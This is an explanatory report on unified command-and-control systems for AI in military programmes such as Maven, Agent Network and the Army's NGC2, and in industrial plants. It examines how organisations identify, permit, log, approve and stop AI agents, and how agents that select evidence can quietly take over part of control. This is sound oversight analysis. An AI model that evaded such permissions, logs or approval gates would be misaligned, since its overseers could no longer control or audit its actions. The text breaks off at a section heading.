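# Governing AI through a unified command-and-control system in military and industrial operations

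## What a unified command-and-control system for AI is

A unified command-and-control system for AI is software that connects sensors, people, machines and AI programs so that one organisation can task and supervise all of them through the same channels. Armed forces are buying such systems, and vendors offer related products to the operators of factories, power grids and waterworks. The American military's concept for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies is called CJADC2 (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control). Its main AI-enabled platform is the Maven Smart System, with Palantir as prime software integrator. Almost every word in the phrase "unified command and control for AI" has more than one meaning, and a proposal can look stronger than it is if it switches between them.

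### Command, control and the AI agent

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines command as the lawful authority a commander has over subordinates through rank or assignment. It defines control as authority that may be less than full command and cover only part of what subordinates do. In *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, Coleman, writing as the colonel in charge of a US Air Force command-and-control wing, more simply defines command as the authority to give direction and control as the act of giving it. Someone can therefore control without commanding. For example, a battle manager who decides where the next fighters go may have no command authority and instead apply the commander's.

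*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the two differently. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes those conditions as events unfold. On Coleman's account, a program can do a battle manager's work as long as a person holds the authority that the program applies. On the second account, the time to watch a program is during an operation, because if it reorders priorities by itself, it has taken over part of control, whether or not anyone meant it to.

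Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned forces or equipment, together with the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. The glossary entry *Command and Control* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures as the means of carrying it out. The official wording covers only commanders' authority over forces. The definition here adds authority over equipment so that it also covers industrial plants, where the owner's authority over staff and machines replaces rank.

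An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For example, a program that keeps a convoy fuelled by querying depots, finding shortfalls and filing resupply requests is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about fuel stocks is not. Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels: the model, which interprets and reasons; the agent, which is the model plus memory, tools and a loop that sequences its steps; and the deployed system, which includes the agents, the operators and the organisation around them. A unified control layer is part of the deployed system. It is the shared software that gives people and agents data, tasks and permissions, and lets the organisation log and stop them. Good test scores for a model are therefore weak evidence that the layer works well.

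### Commanding with AI, and keeping AI under command

In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched a capability called Agent Network. According to Richard and colleagues, its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In the same announcement, the department committed to rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network.

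The idea of a unified command-and-control system for AI combines two separate questions. The first is whether AI can help command an operation, which depends on whether it produces an accurate picture and sound options in time to use them. The second is whether a single architecture can keep AI agents under command, which depends on authority: who started each agent, what it may access or change, who can see what it did, and whether it stops when told to.

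Whether an agent makes good decisions is a separate question from whether its access is controlled and its actions are recorded. An agent might plan well while using someone else's password and leaving no record of its actions. Another might have a verified identity, narrow permissions and a complete log, and still route a convoy over a bridge that collapsed last week.

The questions overlap where AI agents change how C2 works. Richard and colleagues borrow an older scheme that describes any C2 arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Agents change all three, often without the organisation deciding to change them. An agent that chooses which sources to query also chooses what the commander will see. An agent whose memory lasts across watches gives incoming operators context that nobody on the new watch assembled. An agent that assigns work to other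 agents mediates exchanges that staff officers used to manage. A vendor's assurance that the AI "only advises" therefore doesn't settle who has authority, because an adviser that selects the evidence already has a share in the decision.

### From sensor to safety system in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. For example, a tank of liquid may need to stay at 80 °C. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the target temperature, called the set point, and opens or closes a steam valve to reduce the difference. It repeats this cycle continuously without human input. A supervisory system gathers readings from many controllers, raises alarms and lets an operator intervene, for instance by changing the set point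 to 85 °C.

A safety instrumented system is independent of the control system and brings the process to a safe state when limits are crossed. In the tank, it would have its own sensor and shut-off valve, and would cut the steam at, say, 95 °C, regardless of commands from the controller or operator. Because the two systems are separate, a fault, an intruder or a bad AI recommendation that corrupts the set point cannot also disable the shut-off, unless someone has wired the systems together.

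Engineers commonly arrange such equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from field devices to business networks. The levels below follow guidance on AI in OT from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies. The tank is an added example.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The thermometer and the steam valve |
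| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The computer that holds 80 °C |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, operator screens | The screen where the operator changes the set point |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems; historians, which store past readings | The production run and its temperature record |
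| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Customer orders, purchasing, accounts |

Timing requirements at the lower levels can be strict, and mistakes there move valves and motors, while a mistake at level 4 usually causes an error in a document first. A unified control layer spans all these levels, which is much of its appeal, but every new connection between the office and the controller is also a route for an attacker or a wrong instruction.

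The agencies count conventional rule-based automation, including one class of safety instrumented systems, as AI that does not learn from data, though their advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents. A vendor who says a plant "already runs on AI" may therefore mean only that it uses rule-based automation.

### From sensor to weapon

The military chain also begins with sensors. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a group of warships draws on surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports. Software merges these into a common operating picture, a shared display of where forces, threats and assets are. A staff, perhaps with an AI planner, uses that picture to develop courses of action, which are proposed sequences of actions meant to achieve a commander's aim. In a second scenario, the planner delegates supply, strikes and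 intelligence collection to separate subordinate agents and combines their results.

The commander's choice becomes an order, which gets more specific as it passes down the chain of command. In Coleman's examples of each step, an air commander issues a tasking order for the air forces in a theatre, a battle manager pairs fighters with threats, and a controller near the target clears an aircraft to release its weapon.

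Commanders cannot foresee everything when they write orders, so doctrine adds the commander's intent. The Department of Defense defines it as a concise expression of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which lets subordinates carry on without further orders when the plan breaks down. Intent leaves the means open, unlike a set point in a plant, which gives a controller a number and no latitude. An AI agent also receives a goal without a procedure, so in that respect it is closer to the subordinate than to the controller, although it lacks a subordinate's training and cannot be disciplined like one. Military control is also harder than plant control because an opponent actively tries to deceive the sensors, and because a ship under attack has no safe state to return to, whereas a tank in a plant can usually be cooled and left alone.

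### Four meanings of "unified"

"Unified" can mean one body of data that every application reads, one screen that shows everyone the same picture, or one decision-maker, whether a person, a staff or a program, that allocates tasks for the whole operation. It can also mean one system that gives every person and agent a name the software can check, a list of permitted actions, a record of what they did and a means of stopping them.

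Shared data and a shared screen may help people to command, but they do not restrain an AI agent, and they can increase the harm it does by giving it more to read and act on. Keeping agents under command requires identifying them, limiting their permissions, logging their actions and being able to stop them. Whether to have a single decision-maker is a separate choice. An organisation can control its agents well while leaving decisions to dozens of local commanders or shift supervisors.

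The US Army's network programme shows how easily a system can have one of these without the others. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes a long-term effort called Next Generation Command and Control with four technical layers: applications, data, infrastructure (storage and computing) and transport (the radios and satellite links). The data layer is to be a common source for all applications. Yet the Army has given the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions different software prototypes, and officials told GAO that units should have the same data capabilities even where they choose different software. The Army thus intends units to share a body of data without all using the same product. An interim effort called C2 Fix uses commercial software to give users a common operating picture until the new system is fully in the field, so they get a shared screen before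 the full common data layer. The four layers, as GAO describes them, do not include one whose stated job is to grant permissions to AI agents or to halt them. The Army may well have such controls elsewhere, but a buyer could not infer them from the words "common data layer".

A factory can be unified quite differently. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional case in which an operator wants AI to detect likely failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Suppose the generator is in a factory that follows the rest of their advice. The control network sends sensor readings and maintenance records out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. The AI system recommends when to service the generator, maintenance staff decide, and the local controllers regulate the equipment as before. The operator logs the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity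 separate from those of ordinary users and machines, and ideally displays its performance on the screens staff already use. This factory has pooled data, a fairly well-integrated display and an audit trail, but no central decision-maker, and the generator keeps running if the AI fails.

### SAGE

The first large attempt to run an operation through central computers was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an American air-defence network. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which designed it, traces its origin to the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 and the bombers that followed. By full deployment in 1963, SAGE had hundreds of radars and 24 direction centres. *The SAGE Story*, a history by MITRE, the non-profit company that took over its engineering, puts its cost above that of the Manhattan Project. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by the SAGE engineers Everett, Zraket and Bennington,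 describes how work was divided between computers and people. The computer in each centre converted radar reports to a single frame of reference, tracked aircraft, calculated guidance for interceptors and missiles, and generated about two hundred types of display every two and a half seconds. More than a hundred officers and airmen per centre made the tactical judgements, chiefly identifying aircraft and committing weapons. They shared the same data, but each console showed what its operator's task required. Because a computing failure would have left the sector without air defence, the designers installed two identical computers in every centre and copied changes in the air picture to the standby machine several times a minute. By 1963, however, the principal threat had moved from aircraft to missiles, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes.

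### The questions for a judge, in order

Someone deciding whether to accept a proposal for such a system has to answer eight questions. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless. For example, if an agent should never have had access to a valve, testing the agent won't fix that mistake.

1. What does the proposal unify: data, screens, decisions, or control over the agents themselves? A working product in one sense is no evidence of the others.
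2. How much authority should move to the centre? Central direction can coordinate more, and it leaves more to lose when a link or a computer fails.
3. Where may AI sit? In a plant this means which Purdue levels, and whether the AI may only read data or may also change a set point.
4. How good are the plans that the AI produces, compared with what competent staff would produce in the time available?
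5. Is human approval real? An approval gate is a point in a workflow that an AI output cannot pass until an authorised person accepts it. Its worth depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it. A gate whose keeper accepts everything only adds delay.
6. What can testing show? The usual form of answer is an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims.
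7. Can the organisation secure the shared layer, stop it, and carry on without it? Carrying on takes a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating, prepared in advance, for when the AI or the layer is lost.
8. Who answers in law for what the system does? Command rests on lawful authority, and a commander, a plant owner or a supplier can bear legal responsibility in a way that an agent cannot.

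## Establishing what is being unified: the military programmes

Officials and vendors describe nearly every American command-and-control project as unified, integrated or connected. A reader can test such a claim by asking what the project joins and what evidence would show that it has done so. If it joins data, a buyer should be able to see a list of the sources that now feed the system, in formats that other programs can read. If it gives units shared screens, the evidence is which units have accounts and on which networks. If it creates a single decision-maker, that person or office can be identified and has authority to allocate forces. If it gives an organisation control of its AI agents, a tester can look up an agent's identity and permissions, read its log and stop it.

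In its fiscal 2027 budget papers, for example, the Pentagon says it will consolidate "software-centric C2 onto a single pane of glass", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. This plan for a shared screen implies some data sharing, but a screen can display feeds from ten systems that still cannot read one another's data. The plan also leaves open who makes decisions and what an AI agent may do.

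### CJADC2 since 2019

The Department of Defense started CJADC2 in 2019, and the services are building their own systems towards it. The Navy's contribution is Project Overmatch, as Host explained in *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates* (2026), and the Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). CJADC2 is meant to end "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst takes data from one system and enters it by hand in another. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) uses the term. For that audit, GAO interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function.

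GAO found that, six years into the effort, the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation. The department had no framework to guide spending or measure progress, and few people knew what other organisations had learned from their experiments. Overly restrictive classification significantly hindered the sharing of command-and-control data, but the officials GAO spoke to knew of nobody working on a solution, and CJADC2's leaders said such problems were beyond their purview. GAO recommended a framework, a way to share lessons, and an assessment of the main obstacles. The department agreed with two of these recommendations and partly agreed with the third. GAO lists all three as open.

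Classification rules may forbid merging two feeds that software can merge. For every later announcement, therefore, a demonstration on one network is weak evidence that an operation will have the same data.

### What the Maven Smart System joins

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find and track objects in surveillance video with AI. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes how the platform works. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Computer-vision models look for possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and the software draws a yellow box around each one for an analyst to check. In the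 Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects a target, compares the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same interface.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September he was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. The best public measure of the labour saved comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. The true saving is probably smaller because this compares an exercise with a war, but that difference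 is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

There is therefore good evidence that Maven provides shared data and a shared screen, at least for targeting. It is less clear whether it is also a command-and-control system. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* called a platform for situational awareness and one for command and control "two fundamentally different things", and said it would be a big deal if staff began targeting from Maven rather than passing its suggestions to people for review. The demonstrations suggest that the software can already support both uses. The difference is mostly in how a headquarters chooses to work, which it can change without a new contract and possibly without outside scrutiny.

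Maven also gives its users tools for building AI agents. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on a language model without writing code. During the war with Iran, engineers at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 apps in two weeks and deployed them in Maven. One summarised the previous day's aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. About half of the apps remain in use. All these figures come from one official's interview, relayed by The Vanguard USA in *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, and nobody has verified them independently. If they are right, a shared platform can quickly fill with automated tools, and a command that has stopped using about half of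 its apps needs a register of which ones can still access its data.

Users of the platform also shared a single language model. CSIS reports that, as of its writing, Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of the model and to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that putting other models on classified networks took a lot of work. Palantir says its software can work with many models. A buyer who hears that claim should ask how long it would take to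 replace the model on the network where the system runs.

The reported user numbers for Maven are fairly consistent. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, it would have had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and about 127,000 in late September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 for January and over 100,000 for 22 September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Palantir and the Pentagon both have reasons to advertise growth, and their figures don't measure how often people log in. The Marine Corps has published a figure closer to actual use, with about 5,500 Marines using Maven in the month before an August training summit. Its earlier licence covered selected commands on a single secret-level network. Since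 1 October, a new licence has made Maven available to every command, including the reserves, on any network they may use (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Systems outside targeting are less unified. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports Stanley's remarks that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Later that month, however, he told the conference Harper covered that the department was "not good at" understanding its entire data architecture, or at linking supply data back through procurement to the period before goods reach the government. These statements can both be true, because Maven can have a logistics application while much of the supply chain remains outside it. Mazol named a shortage of secure computing as another limit, since the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

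### The program of record and the proposed office

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, directed officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, giving it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. His memo also moved oversight of the platform from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office. It called for a plan to accelerate CJADC2, whose leadership was still undecided seven years after it began. The plan was to consider whether to appoint a single manager for the whole effort and whether a CJADC2 program office should become Maven's permanent home.

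Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the new status mainly signals to the services that they must take on training and maintenance. She also worried that it could slow Maven down, because she thought the platform had grown so fast by having little structure. The former defence official worried that the department could be locked in for a decade if Maven becomes the platform on which all others sit. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Owning the data would make it easier to change suppliers, but the department would still need a substitute for Palantir's software, on which Maven runs.

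The Mission Command Applications budget line, which funds Maven, stood at about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The department wants more than $2 billion for 2027, over eight times the 2026 amount, and plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the four following years, for a total of nearly $10 billion over five years. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to Maven, and $60 million would go to a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections. Officials describe the purpose as moving from "fragmented deployments" to a fully supported joint system, which implies that deployments were still fragmented in 2026.

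Congress had not approved that request by early November. The government was running on a stopgap funding bill due to expire on 11 December, and the annual defence policy bill had stalled in the Senate, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*. The Army has one agreement with Palantir capped at $10 billion and another with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and software, capped at $20 billion. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president said of his company's deal, as quoted in Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

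It is unclear whether Maven became a program of record on time. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cited Feinberg's directive on 24 November, eight weeks after the deadline, but did not report that the transition was complete. By then the Chief Digital and AI Office had become the Super Intelligence Office, under a presidential order requiring federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken the job in the summer, but an anonymous source said she no longer held it.

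The proposed Enterprise Command and Control Program Office is at an even earlier stage. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* reported that, earlier in 2026, Pentagon leaders had suggested creating the office to combine Maven with Edge Data Mesh, another of the AI office's products, in a new platform for CJADC2. In August an official would say only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Vincent's November account places Maven under the renamed AI office and does not mention the proposed one. If the new office opens, it will develop and buy software. It would not become a single operational decision-maker, because commanders would keep their current authority over forces.

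### Agent Network

Agent Network is the programme in which AI comes closest to taking part in command. The AI office leads it with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its agents turn what they find in intelligence and operational systems into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department names two suppliers: Palantir for the command-and-control foundation, which also underpins Maven, and Lumbra, a smaller company, for the software that coordinates the agents.

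The department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. "Select" is harder to interpret than "strike". If the agents read four thousand reports overnight and gave a commander three possible targets in the morning, the commander's choice of one would satisfy this limit, but the agents would already have set aside everything else in the reports. The department does not explain in its announcement whether commanders can see what the agents left out.

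The announcement also does not explain how the department enforces the limit. The department could deny the agents permission to write to any system that issues strike orders, and require an authorised person to accept each option before it moves on. Or it could give the agents broad access and rely on staff to follow the rules. Both arrangements fit the published wording, but only permissions enforced in software would still hold if an agent malfunctioned or an operator was in a hurry. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the department controls the agents, though it is good evidence of the department's policy.

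### Next Generation Command and Control

NGC2 is the Army's replacement for separate systems that manage artillery, logistics and airspace. It has four layers. Suppose a scout sees enemy tanks and marks them on a handheld device, using a program in the application layer. The transport layer carries the report over a radio network or a satellite link. The infrastructure layer, which includes servers at the command post, stores and processes it, with or without a connection to the cloud. The data layer makes it available to every application, so the artillery's and the supply officer's software can both use the sighting without anyone retyping it.

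The Army's $3.3 billion funding request for fiscal 2026 included $1,742 million for transport and $1,211 million for infrastructure, compared with $215 million for applications and $140 million for data, according to GAO. Nearly nine-tenths of the request was for moving, storing and processing data, much of it to replace old equipment. The Army also plans some access control for the software, with applications in a central repository that only credentialed users can open. This restricts who can open the applications but does not by itself limit what an AI agent may do once someone has started it.

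The Army has since moved closer to a single data layer. Anduril had supplied the 4th Infantry Division's prototype and Lockheed Martin the 25th's. In June 2026 the Army picked Anduril to lead a common data layer for both, DefenseScoop reported in *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Anduril's Lattice software will work alongside Palantir's Foundry, and Lockheed will tailor applications to the 25th Division's needs. Anduril hoped to finish the 25th Division's layer by the end of the year. The common layer is already affecting other purchases. An official said the first question when the Army is offered a new sensor is now "does it talk to NGC2?", according to *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

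Planning for the rest of the Army is less developed. Officials told GAO that they tentatively aim to equip 11 divisions and four corps with all four layers by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO's August 2026 audit found that the Army had specific plans only to the end of fiscal 2027, with no detailed schedule naming the units due each year and no cost estimate for the life of the whole effort. The Army estimates that the 4th Division's equipment and software alone cost over $1 billion, and officials expected to spend several billion dollars a year while equipping two divisions or corps annually. At that rate, the Army would equip twelve from 2027 to 2032, or thirteen of the planned fifteen including the 4th Division, so it would have to speed up slightly to meet its target even without delays. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to produce both a schedule and a cost estimate.

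The Army tested the full set of layers at division scale in July 2026, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Project Convergence Capstone 6 lasted ten days and involved about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. Afterwards, Army officials called NGC2 "ready to scale". Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Division, more cautiously called it "functional but not optimized", as Terrill reported in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026). Officials also acknowledged that some hardware had problems in the heat. These assessments come from people responsible for the programme or its use, and include no figures for how quickly or reliably data moved.

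The event was also partly simulated. The 4th Division faced a live opposing force, but computers represented its sister divisions and the assets of III Armored Corps, according to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Simulation is a sensible way to load a network with more traffic than ten thousand people can create, but the exercise is stronger evidence that NGC2 can serve one division than that several divisions and a corps can share it. In September the Army began giving III Armored Corps the infrastructure and transport layers, with data and applications to follow at an unstated date. I Corps was to receive all four layers, starting with software in October, as Lawrence reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). A unit described as "receiving NGC2" can therefore have new radios and servers but no shared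 data.

### One request through a published agent architecture

The American programmes disclose little about how they keep agents under control. Researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology have published a fuller design. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Brazilian navy, army and air force could share. It has a coordinating agent, specialised agents and a mandatory approval gate.

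If a duty officer in an air-defence centre asks what an unidentified aircraft is and how to respond, the system first has to confirm that the request comes from an authenticated person in the chain of command, and logs it. The coordinator then splits the question into smaller tasks. One specialised agent might compare radar tracks with intercepted signals, another might search intelligence reports, and a third might check which interceptors have fuel and ammunition. Each agent can reach only the data and tools that its role requires, so the one that checks fuel cannot read the intelligence reports. The system assembles the results into a threat estimate and a ranked list of responses, with each recommendation traceable to its sources.

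The officer can read all of this at once, but a recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems stops at the approval gate until an authorised person accepts it. For example, a person has to authorise an interceptor's take-off. The design excludes autonomous offensive action.

Permissions also vary with the kind of work, and agents have less freedom to act as their work gets closer to a weapon. In administration, they have the most freedom to search, but they search non-sensitive data and produce only reports and analyses. For strategic work, they may write analyses and scenarios from consolidated intelligence. At the level of a theatre of operations, they may combine data and propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. In tactical use, they may see live sensor data from a ship or unit but may only raise alerts and make suggestions.

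One weakness of the design is that the coordinator decides which questions the other agents receive. If it sends no question about civilian flight plans, the officer gets a well-sourced recommendation that lacks a vital fact, and the approval gate will not reveal the omission. The recommended safeguards include checks for agents that drift from their assigned task, with human review of any deviation, but no command to halt an agent partway through. The proposal is entirely conceptual, and Braga and colleagues have built no prototype. They suggest testing one in a simulated exercise that would measure, among other things, how often people overrule the system and how long approval takes. For a buyer, the paper is mainly useful as a list of what to ask a vendor to show.

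### Allies, and the war in Ukraine

NATO members are among Maven's users, according to CSIS. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) lists sharing information with partners as one of five lines of effort in the plan for carrying out the CJADC2 strategy. The plan relies on protecting each piece of data as well as the network that holds it, so that one system can hold data cleared for different countries. A Maven feature tracks foreign disclosure rules, processes requests and automatically sends releasable material to partner networks. Officers from different allied countries can therefore see different information in the same software. This may be necessary, but it is a narrower kind of unity than "common operating picture" suggests.

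The United Kingdom took part in Capstone 6 with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Their participation shows that the US Army wants NGC2 to work with close allies, but it is not evidence that British and American command systems are permanently connected.

The US Army began C2 Fix, its interim network upgrade, in response to lessons from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Lawrence notes that even a faint radio signal there can give away a unit's position and bring a drone attack within minutes. American signal units therefore want smaller equipment that they can set up, take down and move before an enemy finds them. This creates a tension for any unified system, because a headquarters that relies more on constant data from elsewhere may have to transmit more, which makes it easier to find.

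### What is joined today

| What a programme may unify | In use in 2026 | Planned, proposed or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Maven's feeds for intelligence and targeting; NGC2's data layer in the 4th Infantry Division | The same layer in the 25th Division, then across 11 divisions and four corps; supply data back to procurement |
| Screens | Maven accounts for over 100,000 people, with access open to all Marine commands | Wider access through the $1.5 billion request |
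| Decisions | No single decision-maker; commanders keep their existing authority | A single manager for CJADC2, who would run the programme and not operations |
| Control over AI agents | A stated limit on Agent Network, with no published account of how the department enforces it | The Brazilian scheme of restricted tools, permission levels and an approval gate |

The Pentagon has evidence that it has joined data and screens for targeting, and it has evidence from one division for the Army's network. It has published much less about control over agents, even though Maven's users can already build them and Agent Network already uses them to search operational systems. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, since a military has reasons not to publish how its permissions work. A buyer with the right clearance can ask to see those permissions, and should treat a refusal as a missing answer.

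## Choosing how much to centralise

Once an organisation has joined its data and screens, it can choose whether to move decisions to a headquarters or central control room. The right amount of centralisation can differ by task. For example, an air force may allocate its tanker aircraft from one headquarters but leave each pilot to avoid collisions. A buyer needs to know what each task gains from central direction and what it loses through delay, missing information and shared failure.

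### What one layer gains

A shared layer ends the "swivel chair" retyping that GAO described. It also needs fewer connections. Connecting each of ten systems directly to every other takes 45 connections, any of which can break when someone changes the system at either end, while connecting all ten to a shared layer takes only ten.

The layer can also expose conflicts early. Suppose two factories share a power line that carries 10 megawatts, and each plans to start a 6-megawatt furnace at noon. Together they would overload the line. A planner who has both schedules can move one start to the afternoon, while planners with separate schedules would discover the conflict only when the breaker trips. Armed forces have the same problem with airspace, radio frequencies and fuel.

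If all systems share one set of permissions, an administrator can withdraw a misbehaving AI agent's access once instead of searching each system for its accounts. A shared set of logs also lets an investigator trace an instruction from the agent that issued it to the valve that moved.

Of these gains, only resolving the furnace conflict needs a central decision, and that decision concerns the power line, not how either factory runs. Most of the case for a single layer therefore supports sharing data, permissions and logs. The case for centralising decisions as well is narrower, and four bodies of theory and doctrine limit it.

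### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out his law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. If no column contains the same outcome twice, a regulator facing *r* disturbances with *c* responses cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain, and the regulator would need twelve responses to hold a single outcome.

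Ten sites that can each be in one of four conditions have about a million possible combinations (4¹⁰). If headquarters can only choose among eight standard orders that apply to every site, at least 131,072 outcomes remain. If each site chooses among four responses of its own, the sites can together match every combination. A central computer that sends each site a separate order can do the same, so Ashby's law counts against uniform orders but doesn't show that decisions should be local. Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, which is why distance matters. If each site sends a one-line summary, the centre cannot respond to differences that the summaries leave out.

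The condition about columns often fails in practice. Closing a fuel valve stops a burner whatever caused the fault, so one response deals with many disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving more randomly or less. It also notes that buffering reduces variety without any active response, as when a large tank smooths out an uneven inflow. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. The law remains useful for checking how many situations a proposed centre can tell apart and how many different orders it can give.

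### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Decisions are harder to coordinate when the people or machines making them have different information. Control engineers had conjectured that simple affine rules, which multiply a measurement by a fixed number and add a constant, were always best for a standard class of problems with a linear system, Gaussian noise and a quadratic objective. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, noted that this had been proved only for cases where a single station with perfect memory generates every action. He showed that the conjecture is false without that condition.

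His example has two controllers, which can be called A and B. A quantity starts at a random value *x₀*. Controller A measures it exactly and shifts it by *u₁*, which gives *x₁* = *x₀* + *u₁*. Controller B receives only a noisy reading of *x₁* and subtracts its best estimate, *u₂*. B's action is free, while A's is not, and the aim is to minimise the average of

*k*²*u₁*² + (*x₁* − *u₂*)².

Suppose *k* is 0.1, and the standard deviation is 10 for the starting value and 1 for the noise. By Witsenhausen's formulas, the best pair of simple rules has an average cost of 0.99. He also gave a design in which A moves every positive value to +10 and every negative value to −10. B then only has to tell +10 from −10, and noise of this size almost never prevents that. A's action is now a message to B as well as a correction, and the average cost falls to about 0.40. Witsenhausen knew that even this design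 was far from the best, and he expected that a method for finding the best one would be very difficult to develop.

The example supports sharing data, because if B also had A's measurement, A could do nothing, B could cancel the quantity exactly, and the total penalty would be zero. But Witsenhausen added that links between distant or moving stations have delays, noise and operating costs, and that designers should treat those links as part of the system they are controlling. A shared layer that delivers A's measurement late, or only sometimes, doesn't make the problem this easy.

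The counterexample does not prove that central control is better or that separate controllers must do badly. Even the advantage of complicated rules depends on what the designer wants to minimise. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, showed that simple rules are best when the designer minimises the induced norm, roughly the worst-case ratio of error to disturbance, instead of the average cost. Still, AI agents that each perform well on their own data may work badly together, so a buyer cannot rely on testing each agent alone.

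### What a second of delay costs

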